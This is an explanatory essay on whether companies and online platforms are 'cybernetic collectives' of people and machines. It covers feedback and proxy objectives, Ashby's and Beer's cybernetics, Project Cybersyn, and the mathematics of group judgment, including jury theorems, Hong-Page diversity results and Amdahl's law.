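# Companies, search engines and social networks as collectives of people and machines

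## What it means to call a company or a search engine a cybernetic collective

On 7 September 2018 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, said on the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience* that a company is "essentially a cybernetic collective of people and machines". He described Google Search and social networks such as Facebook, Twitter and Instagram the same way. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in living things and machines, so a cybernetic collective is a group of people and machines linked by feedback, where each part's output changes what the others do next.

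The idea is much older than the podcast, and it combines several claims. Some are nearly obvious and others are hard to establish, so it helps to separate them before asking whether they are true.

### The remark and its setting

Joe Rogan, the comedian who hosts the podcast, asked how far off a "truly sentient" machine was, one that could make up its own mind about right and wrong, or decide to improve itself or protect itself from people. Musk gave no date. He answered by talking about companies, which he said differ in complexity, and then about what he called a collective AI in Google Search. He compared its users to "leaves on a big tree", feeding the network with questions and answers. "We're all collectively programming the AI," he said, and he described Google and the people who connect to it as "one giant cybernetic collective". In *The Most Far-Out Statements From Elon Musk’s Wide-Ranging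 Interview With Joe Rogan*, written the next day, Tangermann also treats the passage as the reply to the question about sentience, and doubts that readers will be able to work out what Musk meant.

Musk's answer is odd unless the listener fills in a missing step. He had just said that AI would end up outside human control, and that the most likely danger before then was people using it as a weapon against each other. He may have meant that people already belong to larger systems that no single person controls, so the arrival of a machine mind would be a change of degree. This is a guess, because he began with "you could argue" and never explained the argument.

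A little later Musk called people the "biological bootloader" for AI, after the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a bigger one. He also argued that online systems succeed by drawing an emotional response: "The more limbic resonance, the more engagement." The limbic system is a traditional name for a set of brain structures involved in emotion, but Musk used "limbic" loosely, for primal drives in general. In *Elon Musk Smokes Weed and Talks Cybernetic A.I. Collectives on Joe Rogan*, Brown connected these remarks with Musk's older view that people should merge with AI before it overtakes them.

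Two full transcripts, from The Singju Post and Sonix's *Joe Rogan Experience #1169*, agree on every phrase of Musk's quoted above. They differ elsewhere, and the Singju Post transcript has clear errors. It calls the social networks "collectors", and it has Musk deny that the human limbic system shapes AI, although he asserts this in the next sentence. organism.earth misattributes to Musk a line about "a combination of electronics and biology". The transcript with speaker names gives it to Rogan, who was comparing the whole arrangement to an organism, a stronger claim than Musk's. Sources also vary on the date. Chapman (2018), in *Elon Musk muses about life over whiskey and weed*, reported that the conversation began late on Thursday 6 September and ran into the Friday.

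### From a thermostat to a page of search results

Cybernetics covers more than computers, though many people associate "cyber" with them. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field with his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, which *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes as a study of control and communication in the organism and the machine. The field included human groups from early on. Wiener belonged to the Macy conferences, a series of meetings in the 1940s and early 1950s whose title referred to feedback mechanisms in "Biological and Social Systems" (Glanville, 2024). So even a firm with typewriters and paper ledgers could qualify as cybernetic, and Musk's use of the word for companies fits its early meaning.

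Caltech's companion page to an engineering textbook by Karl Johan Åström and Richard Murray defines feedback as an interaction of two or more dynamical systems (things whose state changes over time) in which each influences the other, so that their behaviour is strongly coupled. A feedback loop measures the result of an action and uses the measurement to adjust the next action.

The household thermostat is the usual example. Dubberly Design Office's *Systems Theory in Design* (2020) describes a mechanical one, in which a coil made of two metals is attached to the lever that sets the temperature. The metals expand by different amounts as they warm, so the coil winds or unwinds as the room's temperature changes, moving an electrical contact with it. When the room cools, the contact closes a circuit and the heater turns on. When the room warms, the coil pulls the contact away and the heater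 turns off. The temperature moves a little above and below the setting as the heater cycles. Engineers call this negative feedback because a departure from the setting causes a change that reduces the departure.

The thermostat's owner feels cold, moves the lever, waits, and moves it again. The owner and the thermostat change each other's behaviour, so they form a very small cybernetic collective by the definition above.

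Search results can also form a feedback loop, with clicks in place of temperature. Suppose a search engine lists two equally useful pages, A above B, and out of every 100 users, 60 click the first result and 30 click the second simply because people read from the top. If the engine ranks pages by total clicks, A stays on top with 60 clicks to B's 30. After the next 100 users, the totals are 120 and 60. The gap keeps growing even though the pages are equally good, and B would have stayed on top if it had started there. This is called positive feedback because the loop enlarges a difference instead of shrinking it as a thermostat does.

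Engineers can correct for position by dividing each page's clicks by the number that its place alone would attract. If page A gets 60 clicks in first place, where 60 are expected, and page B gets 30 in second, where 30 are expected, both score 1. If B is the better page and gets 36 clicks in second place, it scores 36/30, or 1.2, and moves above A. The next users see the new order, and their clicks feed the next ranking.

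Musk's phrase "collectively programming the AI" rather overstates the users' role. A thermostat's owner chooses the setting, but in the search example engineers decided that clicks count and how to weigh them, and the users only supply the measurements.

Clicks in this example are a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what people want. People want useful pages, but a page with a lurid title may get many clicks and disappoint the people who open it. Musk's line about limbic resonance describes the same risk on social networks. If a network selects posts for engagement, and emotion drives engagement, the feed will fill with emotional posts whether or not readers are glad to see them.

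Wiener had already described the general problem in 1960. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, he wrote, could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener warned of a worse case, in which a machine that learns to fight from war games may win on points at the cost of national survival, if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country needs. He concluded that people had better make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Researchers now call this alignment, meaning the match between what a system pursues and what the people it serves or affects want.

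### Four claims in one phrase

Calling Google or Tesla a cybernetic collective could mean at least four things.

- The coupling claim: people and machines in a firm or on a platform form one feedback system.
- The performance claim: such a system solves problems better than its members could alone.
- The goal claim: such a system pursues goals that are not simply those of its members.
- The AI-risk claim: experience with such systems tells us what advanced AI will do and how to govern it.

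Musk asserted the coupling claim outright. His phrase about a collective AI suggests the performance claim, and his remark on limbic resonance comes close to the goal claim. The AI-risk claim comes in only because he was answering a question about sentient machines. None of these three claims follows from the coupling claim, though it is so plausible that it makes them seem more credible.

The thermostat and its owner are coupled, but if the task is to hold the room at 20 degrees, the thermostat does it alone once somebody has set the lever. Further adjustments by the owner add nothing. An owner who pushes the lever to 30 to warm the room faster makes things worse, because this kind of heater is either on or off, so the room warms no faster and overshoots. If the task is instead to keep the owner comfortable, the pair may well do better than either member alone. The performance claim is therefore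 neither true nor false until someone names the task and the comparison.

The performance claim can also hold where the goal claim fails. Suppose five people guess the number of beans in a jar that holds 1,000. They say 600, 800, 1,100, 1,200 and 1,400. The average is 1,020, which is off by 20, while the best individual guess is off by 100. This is a minimal form of collective intelligence, a group's ability to solve problems, measured by the group's own output. The errors cancel because of the numbers chosen here. If all five people had guessed low, the average would be low too. But nothing adjusts the average toward a goal. If somebody adds beans to the jar, it stays at 1,020 until people guess again. The guessers don't need to see one another's answers, so the group can also do well without coupling.

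Wiener's bottle factory is the opposite case, and it shows that a system can have a goal of its own and still perform badly. The factory keeps working towards a target that its owner does not share. The owner measures performance in money, and by that measure the man and machine together do worse than a cautious man with a notebook.

The AI-risk claim has to be judged separately from the other three. Even if those were true of every company, a company might still be a poor stand-in for superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Companies run on people, who sleep, quit, talk to journalists and sometimes refuse orders. Perhaps that keeps a company's conduct within bounds, and an AI system might have no similar restraint. Advanced AI could also be dangerous in ways that have no precedent in business.

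### What would count as evidence

To show that people and machines are coupled, the evidence has to show influence in both directions. A correlation between posts and searches is not enough, because an event such as an earthquake changes what people type and what a network displays at the same time. Company records or sworn testimony can show whether user behaviour alters a ranking. Experiments that change the feed for only some users can show whether the ranking alters behaviour. Feedback must also arrive in time to be useful. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. A manager who receives the figures after the damage is done is hardly part of a feedback loop in practice, even if the organisation chart shows one.

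Testing the performance claim means comparing the group with its best member working alone on the same task and, if the group includes a machine, with the machine working alone too. In some settings the claim is trivially true, since no single person could build as many cars in a year as a carmaker does. The interesting cases concern judgment, where adding members may improve a decision or make it worse.

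Musk himself has since come close to denying that people and machines do best together. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison that purely AI and robotic corporations "will vastly outperform any corporations that have people in the loop". He compared this to the spreadsheet, which replaced whole floors of clerks doing sums and would be worse if people calculated a few of its cells by hand. This is a good argument about arithmetic, but it shows much less about work in which people supply information or catch errors that the machine would miss.

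Musk's own AI company, xAI, was trying something similar. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) described its Macrohard project as a software company run by AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little step-by-step human direction. A month later, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain* that xAI's biggest AI bet had stalled. The stall does not refute Musk's forecast, but the forecast cannot yet count as evidence.

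The claim that a collective pursues goals is harder to test, partly because "pursue" sounds like a word for minds, though it can also describe a system without one. One test is to disturb the system and see whether it restores the outcome, as a thermostat does when it runs the heater for longer after someone opens a window. For a firm, this could mean replacing the managers and watching whether the old practices return. Even if they do, the goal may simply belong to some of the members. Shareholders generally want revenue, so a firm that chases it may only be doing what its owners ask. This applies to the AI labs that Musk insisted on calling "revenue maximizing corporations" in the 2026 conversation. The claim would have better support if owners, staff and customers would all prefer a different result on reflection, and the system kept producing the old one. Asking them is a start, though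 members see only a small part of what they belong to. Wiener made this point about science, where fifty years are like a day in one person's life and a scientist can only partly check whether the enterprise serves the ends he cares about.

To support the AI-risk claim, someone has to identify what makes companies behave as they do, show that advanced AI shares it, and then make a correct prediction from it. One way to try this is to study groups of AI agents, which can divide work and exchange messages as a firm's staff do, but without any people. The half of the claim about governance needs its own test, because a remedy may work on firms for reasons that don't apply to AI. For example, a fine deters a company whose owners mind losing money. Musk himself gave a reason to doubt this half of the claim in the same 2018 conversation. He recalled that carmakers had fought seat-belt rules for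 more than a decade, and said that regulators would not have that much time with AI.

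## How cybernetics explains control in large organisations

The people and machines in a firm affect one another. From the 1950s, cyberneticians studied how much control a feedback loop can provide. Their best-known result is a limit on that control, which applies to a clerk with a rule book as much as to a thermostat.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, described regulation as a game played on a table of rows and columns. The first player, representing whatever disturbs the system, picks a row. The second player, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome. Ashby called the number of distinguishable possibilities in a set its "variety", and asked how small the regulator can make the variety of outcomes.

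Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so the same response to two different disturbances always gives different outcomes. A regulator with *c* columns, one for each response, can therefore bring at most *c* rows to any particular outcome. If there are *r* rows, one for each disturbance, at least *r*/*c* different outcomes will occur, which is the law of requisite variety.

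Suppose a company receives 1,000 kinds of complaint and permits its staff 10 responses. If Ashby's condition holds, any single outcome, including "problem solved", can result from at most 10 of the 1,000 kinds of complaint. Customers therefore end up in at least 1,000/10 = 100 different situations, whichever responses the staff choose.

With logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

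In bits (logarithms to base 2), 1,000 kinds of complaint are about 9.97 and 10 responses are about 3.32. The difference is about 6.64 bits, which again corresponds to 100 outcomes.

Real companies do better than this because the condition rarely holds in full. For example, a refund may settle a late parcel and a torn shirt equally well. Ashby also covered this case. If one response can bring up to *k* disturbances to the same outcome, the minimum number of outcomes falls to *r*/(*kc*). With *k* = 20, the company could reduce the number of outcomes to 5. With *k* = 100, its 10 responses might be enough to solve every complaint.

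In *The Law of Requisite Variety* on Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Joslyn call this effect buffering. They warn that a controller does not always need at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, although a popular version of the law says it does. A bacterium, for example, can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

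The regulator also has to know which disturbance it faces. Ashby showed that its capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity to carry information. If the company's staff see only which of four boxes a customer ticked on the complaint form, they have no basis for using more than four responses. Under the original condition, the minimum number of outcomes then rises from 100 to 250.

Feedback also corrects an error only after it has begun. When a cold flask is put into a water bath, the thermostat reacts only once the water has started to cool. Ashby argued that a regulator of this kind can never be perfect, because the better it holds the temperature steady, the less information it gets about what is disturbing the water. A company that relies on complaints to find its faults has the same problem, because it learns of a fault only after someone has suffered from it.

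*The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls the law of requisite variety "a limited tautology" and argues that people who treat it as an empirical truth may miss options when they design controllers. Ashby would have more or less accepted the first point, since he wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment" and compared it to the statement that four objects can form a square while three cannot. The second point matters more in practice, because a manager who takes the law to mean "add more responses" may overlook a cheaper remedy, such as changing the product so that fewer kinds of complaint arise.

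Ashby concluded from the law that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to that of one man, although people commonly described his control as total. He added that the future would have to test this claim. Whether he was right depends largely on whether one counts a dictator's subordinates as part of the regulator or as part of what he has to regulate, and the same goes for a chief executive.

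### Beer's five systems, in a bakery company

Stafford Beer (1989), in *The Viable System Model*, described how he had built a theory of management on Ashby's law. Beer was a British consultant who had once been production controller of a steelworks. Some people objected that the law was tautologous, and he replied that all mathematics is either tautologous or wrong. He told those who found it obvious that managers constantly acted as if it were false.

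He asked what makes an organisation viable, meaning capable of independent existence, and answered with five numbered subsystems. *The Cybersystemic Praxis Demands Governance Innovations* (Raúl Espejo, 2015) calls their functions implementation, coordination, cohesion, intelligence and policy, with audit as a sixth label. Here is how they might look in a company with four bakeries and a head office.

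1. System One consists of the bakeries, which do the work that the company exists to do. Each has its own manager and customers, and Beer would count each as a viable system with five subsystems of its own. He called this nesting recursion.
2. System Two keeps the bakeries from upsetting one another. If flour runs short and all four double their next order, the company swings from shortage to glut. A shared delivery timetable damps the swing.
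3. System Three manages the company as it is today. Its staff divide money and equipment among the bakeries and hold the managers to their results. They also audit, which may mean turning up unannounced to count loaves.
4. System Four deals with the outside world and the future. Its staff watch the supermarkets and the price of wheat, and ask whether people will still want white bread in ten years.
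5. System Five sets policy and settles what kind of company this is. When System Three's managers want new ovens and System Four's want a gluten-free range, somebody here has to decide.

Head office can't follow everything that happens in four bakeries, so managers have to condense what they report. Four bakeries that each sell 40 products produce 160 sales figures a day. If managers report only the figures outside an expected range, and one in 20 falls outside it, head office reads 8. Beer called this attenuating variety. Some of what a filter removes can't be recovered. Beer's example was a works that adds up the output of its three shifts. In a bakery, shifts that bake 900, 900 and 600 loaves produce the same total as three shifts of 800, so head office can't tell from the 2,400 loaves that the night shift had a faulty oven.

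Head office cannot write an instruction for every situation, so managers lower down have to add detail to the ones it sends. "No shop runs out of bread before five" is short, but a bakery manager who knows the shops can turn it into baking times, van routes and a staff rota. Beer called this amplification. He compared a good instruction to a map reference, a few characters that identify an exact place for anyone who has the map. An order to cut all costs by 10 per cent lacks this precision, because a bakery that wastes a fifth of its flour would make the same cut as one that wastes none.

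More information does not help a manager who has no way to act on it. Beer pointed out that psychiatrists had a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments, so finer diagnosis did little to help them manage the illness.

He also described how the top of a firm fails. Directors in System Five have usually come up through System Three, and are uncomfortable with having no clear duties "beyond being wise and pleasant". When something breaks, they start working on the problem they understand, and nobody is left to plan.

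But recognition is weak evidence for Beer's model. He listed applications from banks to railways, but most were consultancy work, and he admitted that nobody had kept a systematic archive. He held that the five subsystems are necessary and sufficient for viability, yet in the same paper he called the number five arbitrary. If a firm with no System Four survives for decades, a defender of the model can always say that the firm is barely viable, or that someone, such as a salesman, has been doing System Four's job unnoticed. The model seems more useful as a checklist for finding faults than as a tested theory of why organisations survive.

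### Project Cybersyn in Chile

The most ambitious trial of Beer's ideas began in July 1971, when he received a letter from Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer. Flores worked for the agency that was nationalising Chilean industry under President Salvador Allende, and he wanted to apply cybernetics to its management. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) reports that by the end of 1971 the state had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies. The government divided management posts among the political parties, and Medina records that workers in some factories refused to listen to managers from a rival party.

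The resulting system, Project Cybersyn, had four parts, which Medina describes in *Project Cybersyn*. The first was a network of telex machines, which sent typed production figures over a line to Santiago. Chile was short of foreign currency, so it helped that the state telecommunications company had 400 unused machines in storage. The second was Cyberstride, a program that ran on a single mainframe and estimated whether a new figure marked the start of a trend, a lasting jump or a passing anomaly. In Beer's terms it was an attenuator, meant to replace long printed reports with warnings about the factories that most needed attention. The third was an economic simulator for trying out policies. The last was an operations room, which Beer wanted people to think of as "a control machine comprising men and artifacts in symbiotic relationship", a phrase close to the one Musk used 46 years later.

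Cybersyn's hardest test came in October 1972, when thousands of truck owners began a national strike that threatened to stop the economy. The government extended the telex network along the length of the country. Officials used it to find out which roads were open, track the trucks they still had, and send fuel and raw materials where they were most needed. Beer estimated the traffic at 2,000 messages a day. Medina judges that the network helped the government survive.

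The strike is good evidence for the value of a fast communication channel, but much weaker evidence for the rest of Beer's theory. People read the messages and decided where to send the trucks, and they did not need forecasting software or a simulator to do it. The operations room was still a prototype when Allende visited it at the end of the year.

Flores came to doubt that Cybersyn could do much about runaway inflation, the lack of foreign credit, falling copper prices or black-market hoarding. Ashby's law suggests a reason, which is that better information from the factories gave the government no new way to respond to a fall in the price of copper. Beer instead concluded that the system should be extended to distribution and consumption, but by April 1973 he was writing of his frustration that the government was not using the technology as he had intended. The military coup of 11 September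 1973 ended the project, which the Chileans had never completely implemented, according to *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2011).

Writers disagree about what kind of control Cybersyn would have brought. Allende had told Beer that it must decentralise control and give workers a part in decisions. Reason's *Katherine Mangu-Ward on Chile's Socialist Cybernetics* (2012) presents it as a tool for "powerful men" to decide about production, labour and transport. Medina sees the same struggle between central and local control in the design that troubled Allende's whole programme. The sceptics have a somewhat stronger case, because specialists in operations research, the mathematical study of how organisations run, were to choose the indicators for each factory. Beer called for workers to model their own plants only after the strike, and the coup left little time to find out whether this would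 have changed anything.

### Complaints that reach nobody

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), which draws heavily on Beer, the economist Dan Davies is concerned with news that never reaches anyone who could act on it, whereas Cybersyn's builders worried about news reaching the government too late. He uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that separates the people a decision affects from anyone with the power to change it.

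An airline passenger who loses a seat on an overbooked flight can complain to the agent at the gate. The agent applies a policy but can't change it, and the people who wrote the policy never meet the passenger. The passenger's anger therefore reaches only the agent. The airline is like a thermostat whose wire to the heater has been cut, so the heater stays off as the room gets colder.

The company with 1,000 kinds of complaint and 10 responses could easily build such a sink. Some complaints will fit none of the 10. With working feedback, staff would count these complaints and pass them to somebody who could authorise an eleventh response, but in a sink they choose the nearest response and close the case. The number of closed cases then looks good even when complaints are unresolved, which makes it a poor proxy objective for customer satisfaction.

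Every large organisation has to filter what reaches the top. A filter becomes an accountability sink when there is no way round it, such as an audit or a manager with the authority to make exceptions. Some insulation is desirable, provided that complaints about the rules can reach the people who write them. For example, a tax official who cannot bend the rules for a charming taxpayer treats people more equally. Davies argues mainly from cases, so it is hard to say how common accountability sinks are, but one could check a single company by asking when a complaint last changed a rule.

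### From a ship's bridge to a global brain

In the bakery and the airline, people do the thinking and the channels carry their messages. This division is less clear in the navigation team of a US Navy ship, which the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied and described in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995).

When the ship is near land, sailors on each side sight landmarks through telescopic instruments and read off the direction of each. They report these bearings by telephone to a recorder, who writes them in a log. A plotter sets each bearing on a protractor and draws a line on the chart. The ship is where the lines cross, and the team repeats the cycle every few minutes. Nobody does any trigonometry, because the chart and protractor let the plotter find the position by drawing lines. Hutchins called this distributed cognition because the computation is spread over the crew and their instruments.

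On one approach to harbour, the ship's gyrocompass failed, and the team had to correct the bearings by adding several numbers together. They kept changing who did which additions until they had a workable division of labour. Hutchins argued that the team found this solution before any of its members understood it.

Hutchins's observations support the coupling claim better than an organisation chart does, because he followed the information from person to instrument to person. They also give some support to the performance claim, though he had no comparison group. However, the navy had already supplied the goal, the charts and the training, and at the end of each cycle the plotter could see on the chart where the ship was. Accepting everything Hutchins observed does not require supposing that the team had a mind of its own.

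Francis Heylighen, who co-wrote the page on Ashby's law, has taken the idea much further. His global brain hypothesis is that people, computers and the networks between them are coming to work like the nervous system of a single planetary organism. In 1996 he and Johan Bollen proposed a web whose links would grow stronger as people followed them, roughly as connections between neurons strengthen with use. Such a web would have the same weakness as a search engine that ranks pages by clicks.

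A common objection is that a planet-wide network has no controller and no shared goal. The lack of a controller is the smaller problem, since no single neuron runs a brain, markets combine scattered information without a central planner, and Heylighen expects order to arise from many local adjustments. The lack of a shared goal is harder to dismiss. Ashby wrote that before anyone can even discuss regulation, "we must know what is important and what is wanted", and throughout his book he took the goal as given from outside. A bakery company has a board to choose its goal, but billions of internet users want different things, and the network spreads their disagreements as readily as their knowledge. Defining the network's goal as whatever it keeps stable would be too broad, because a traffic jam would then have a goal too.

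Beer met this difficulty in Chile. He had reserved System Five for Allende, but when he reached it in his explanation, the president said, "At last, *el pueblo*" (the people). Beer later wrote that such choices reflect "the observer's imputations of purpose". An observer of Google could place the founders, the shareholders or the users in System Five, and would describe a different organism each time.

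Ashby's law does not require any such organism. Once somebody has specified the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes that count as different, the law sets a minimum for a board of directors, a clerk or a thermostat. Because it applies even to a thermostat, it cannot show that a company thinks. Ashby wrote that cybernetics asks "what does it do?" rather than "what is this thing?" A company might answer every complaint correctly using a room full of clerks who have each learned one page of the manual.

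## When many minds judge better than one: the mathematics

Five people's combined guess at the number of beans in a jar can be more accurate than the best individual guess if their errors happen to cancel. For groups to outperform individuals more generally, the errors have to cancel reliably. The mathematics of voting and averaging gives fairly exact conditions for this, which companies and social networks can easily violate.

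### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. He assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that the voters are independent, so learning that one is right gives no information about whether the others are. *Jury Theorems* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that under these assumptions the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows.

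Suppose three voters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than one voter alone. With 11 voters, the majority is right about 75% of the time.

If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority has about a 98% chance of being right. On average, 101 × 0.6 = 60.6 of them vote correctly. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically differs from this average, is √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. The majority is wrong only when 50 or fewer people vote correctly, and 50 is about two standard deviations below the average.

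The same arithmetic makes a majority vote less accurate than a single voter when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of the 101 voters has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

Condorcet also assumed that all voters have equal ability, so his theorem does not settle whether a group beats its best member. Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time votes with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right only 79% of the time, so the company would do better to ask the expert alone, though often it doesn't know who the expert is. It would take about 40 of the weaker colleagues, voting without her, to match her accuracy.

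### Why 1,000 opinions may be worth ten

Independence is hard to secure, because even people who vote in secret and never meet can make the same mistake if they heard the same lying witness or learned the same faulty method. *Jury Theorems* calls such influences common causes.

Suppose that *n* people estimate a quantity, such as next year's sales. Their errors average zero and have variance σ² (the average squared error). Any two people's errors have correlation *r*, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the group's average is then

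σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The average of *m* independent estimates has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the group is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 1,000 people and *r* = 0.1, *m* is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. With a million people, *m* would still be about 10, because it can never exceed 1/*r*. Reducing the correlation helps much more than adding people. At *r* = 0.01, *m* is about 91 for the original 1,000 people.

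This formula applies to averages. For a majority vote, how the shared errors arise also matters. Suppose the evidence is helpful in 90% of cases, where each voter is right 62.5% of the time, and misleading in the other 10%, where each is right 37.5% of the time. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall, and the correlation between voters is only about 0.02. But the majority of 101 voters is right about 90% of the time instead of 98%, and adding voters cannot raise this above 90%, because a large group nearly always gets the misleading cases wrong.

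Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a jury theorem in which large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". They assume that helpful evidence is at least as common as equally misleading evidence. Without that assumption, a crowd can do worse than one member. For example, if the evidence is slightly misleading in 60% of cases, each voter might be right 48% of the time in those cases and 78% of the time in the rest. Each voter would then be right 60% of the time on average, but a very large crowd would get only the helpful cases right, which are 40% of the total.

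A shared social media feed is a common cause. If the network shows a million users the same misleading chart, they can all draw the same wrong conclusion without consulting one another. A shared AI model may raise *r* further because it can supply the conclusion as well as the evidence.

For example, suppose the 101 voters can consult an AI model that is right 80% of the time. Each voter copies its answer in a random third of cases and otherwise decides alone. This raises each voter's accuracy from 60% to about 67%. But when the model is wrong, only the voters who decided alone can be right, so each voter's chance of being right falls to 2/3 × 60% = 40%, and the majority is almost certain to be wrong. The majority's accuracy therefore falls from 98% to about 80%, although every voter has become more accurate. In a very large group, the majority's accuracy falls to about 80% as soon as voters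 copy the model in more than one case in six.

A person who has to decide alone still gains from a good model. A group would gain more if its members first recorded their own answers and then counted the model as one more voter, perhaps with extra weight.

### Hong and Page on diversity

Groups also search for solutions, and one member's good idea can be enough. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated this search with simple algorithms. They placed 2,000 possible solutions around a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each algorithm had three different step lengths between 1 and 12. An algorithm with steps of 1, 4 and 11 checks the solutions that many places ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps leads to one. In a group, each algorithm starts where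 the previous one stopped, and the search ends only when none of them can find a higher value.

Over 50 trials, a group of the ten algorithms with the best individual scores reached an average value of 92.56, while a group of ten random algorithms reached 94.53. The best performers tended to use the same steps, so they got stuck in the same places. Choosing at random also meant little loss of individual ability, since in one typical run the best algorithm scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3.

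Hong and Page added a theorem. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example that satisfies the theorem's assumptions. The example has four solutions, a, b, c and d, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. Algorithm 1 moves from a to b and from c to d. Algorithm 2 moves only from b to c, and algorithm 3 only from a to b. Algorithm 1 has the best average score, but two copies of it are no better than one, because both get stuck at b. Algorithms 1 and 2 together always reach d.

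The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem contains little more than this. It requires an unlimited supply of copies of each algorithm. Thompson imagined six algorithms, one for each face of a die. A group chosen by throwing the die 50 times will very probably include all six. If the die is thrown 10,000 times and only the best 50 algorithms are kept, those 50 will very probably all be copies of the best one. The theorem compares groups like these, but an employer can't hire 50 copies of the best applicant. Without copies, the best two algorithms in Romaniega's example may be 1 and 2, and then the "best" group also succeeds every time.

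Thompson also found that the theorem was false as Hong and Page had stated it, because they had not ruled out two solutions having the same value. She attributed the simulation's result to randomness, which often improves algorithms. The groups she built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median random group.

*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) replies that Thompson's mathematical criticisms are "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, but finds her point about randomness valuable. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) tested and rejected that point in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. Hong and Page had measured diversity by comparing steps position by position, so the algorithms (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) counted as completely different even though they use the same steps. Grim and colleagues instead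 built groups whose members together covered as many different steps as possible, and these groups beat the random ones.

Grim and colleagues also found a limit to Hong and Page's result. Hong and Page gave every solution a random value, so an algorithm that did well on one problem had no particular advantage on the next, and its high score reflected luck more than expertise. When Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring solutions similar values, some algorithms did well on problem after problem, and groups of the best performers did slightly better than random groups. Random groups regained the lead when the algorithms could use a wider range of steps.

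*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that Hong and Page's models can't reliably show when diversity beats ability, while Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, argues that critics have been too quick to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies. Thompson seems right that the theorem is no guide to hiring. The simulation supports the more modest point that a group gets stuck only where all its members do, so a slightly weaker member with different blind spots may add more than another strong one with the same blind spots.

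Even this assumes that every algorithm in the simulation can tell at once whether a new solution is better, so a bad suggestion never does any harm. A board choosing between two strategies has no such test, and the director with the different idea may be wrong.

### When one member has too much influence

Members of real groups also listen to one another. The economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson studied groups whose members repeatedly replace their estimates with a weighted average of the estimates around them. In a connected group, the members generally come to agree. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) summarises research of this kind as showing that the consensus tracks the truth only if influence is spread widely enough.

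In Golub and Jackson's model, the group's final consensus is a weighted average of the members' initial estimates. Each weight measures a member's influence, and the weights add up to 1. When the initial errors are independent and average zero, the consensus of a growing group approaches the truth only if the largest weight shrinks towards zero.

Suppose each of 1,000 people gives 30% of the weight to one prominent person and spreads the other 70% evenly over everyone else. The variance of the consensus is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.3² + 999 × (0.7/999)², or about 0.0905. The consensus is therefore only as accurate as the average of 1/0.0905, or about 11, independent people's estimates. With a million people, the number would still be about 11.

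Everyone in this group eventually agrees, so agreement alone is poor evidence that a group is right. Laboratory experiments on social influence have tested how far real groups behave this way. An organisation can guard against the problem by collecting estimates before the chief executive speaks.

### Why more people may not be faster

A group can also fail to be quick. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl devised for machines with several processors, applies equally well to people. If a fraction *s* of a job has to happen in sequence and *n* workers can share the rest equally, the job goes faster by a factor of

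1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

Suppose a job takes one person 10 days, and 2 of those days are spent on steps that can't be divided among people, so *s* = 0.2. Four people finish in 2 + 8/4 = 4 days, which is 2.5 times as fast. Sixteen people are 4 times as fast, and 100 are about 4.8 times as fast. Adding people can never make the job more than 5 times as fast, because the 2 days remain. Going beyond that limit requires doing those steps faster, which is one reason to treat the speed of AI separately from the size of a company.

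Amdahl's law is optimistic because it leaves out the work of coordination. A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, and each pair is a channel that may need attention. Five people have 10 channels, 50 have 1,225 and 100 have 4,950.

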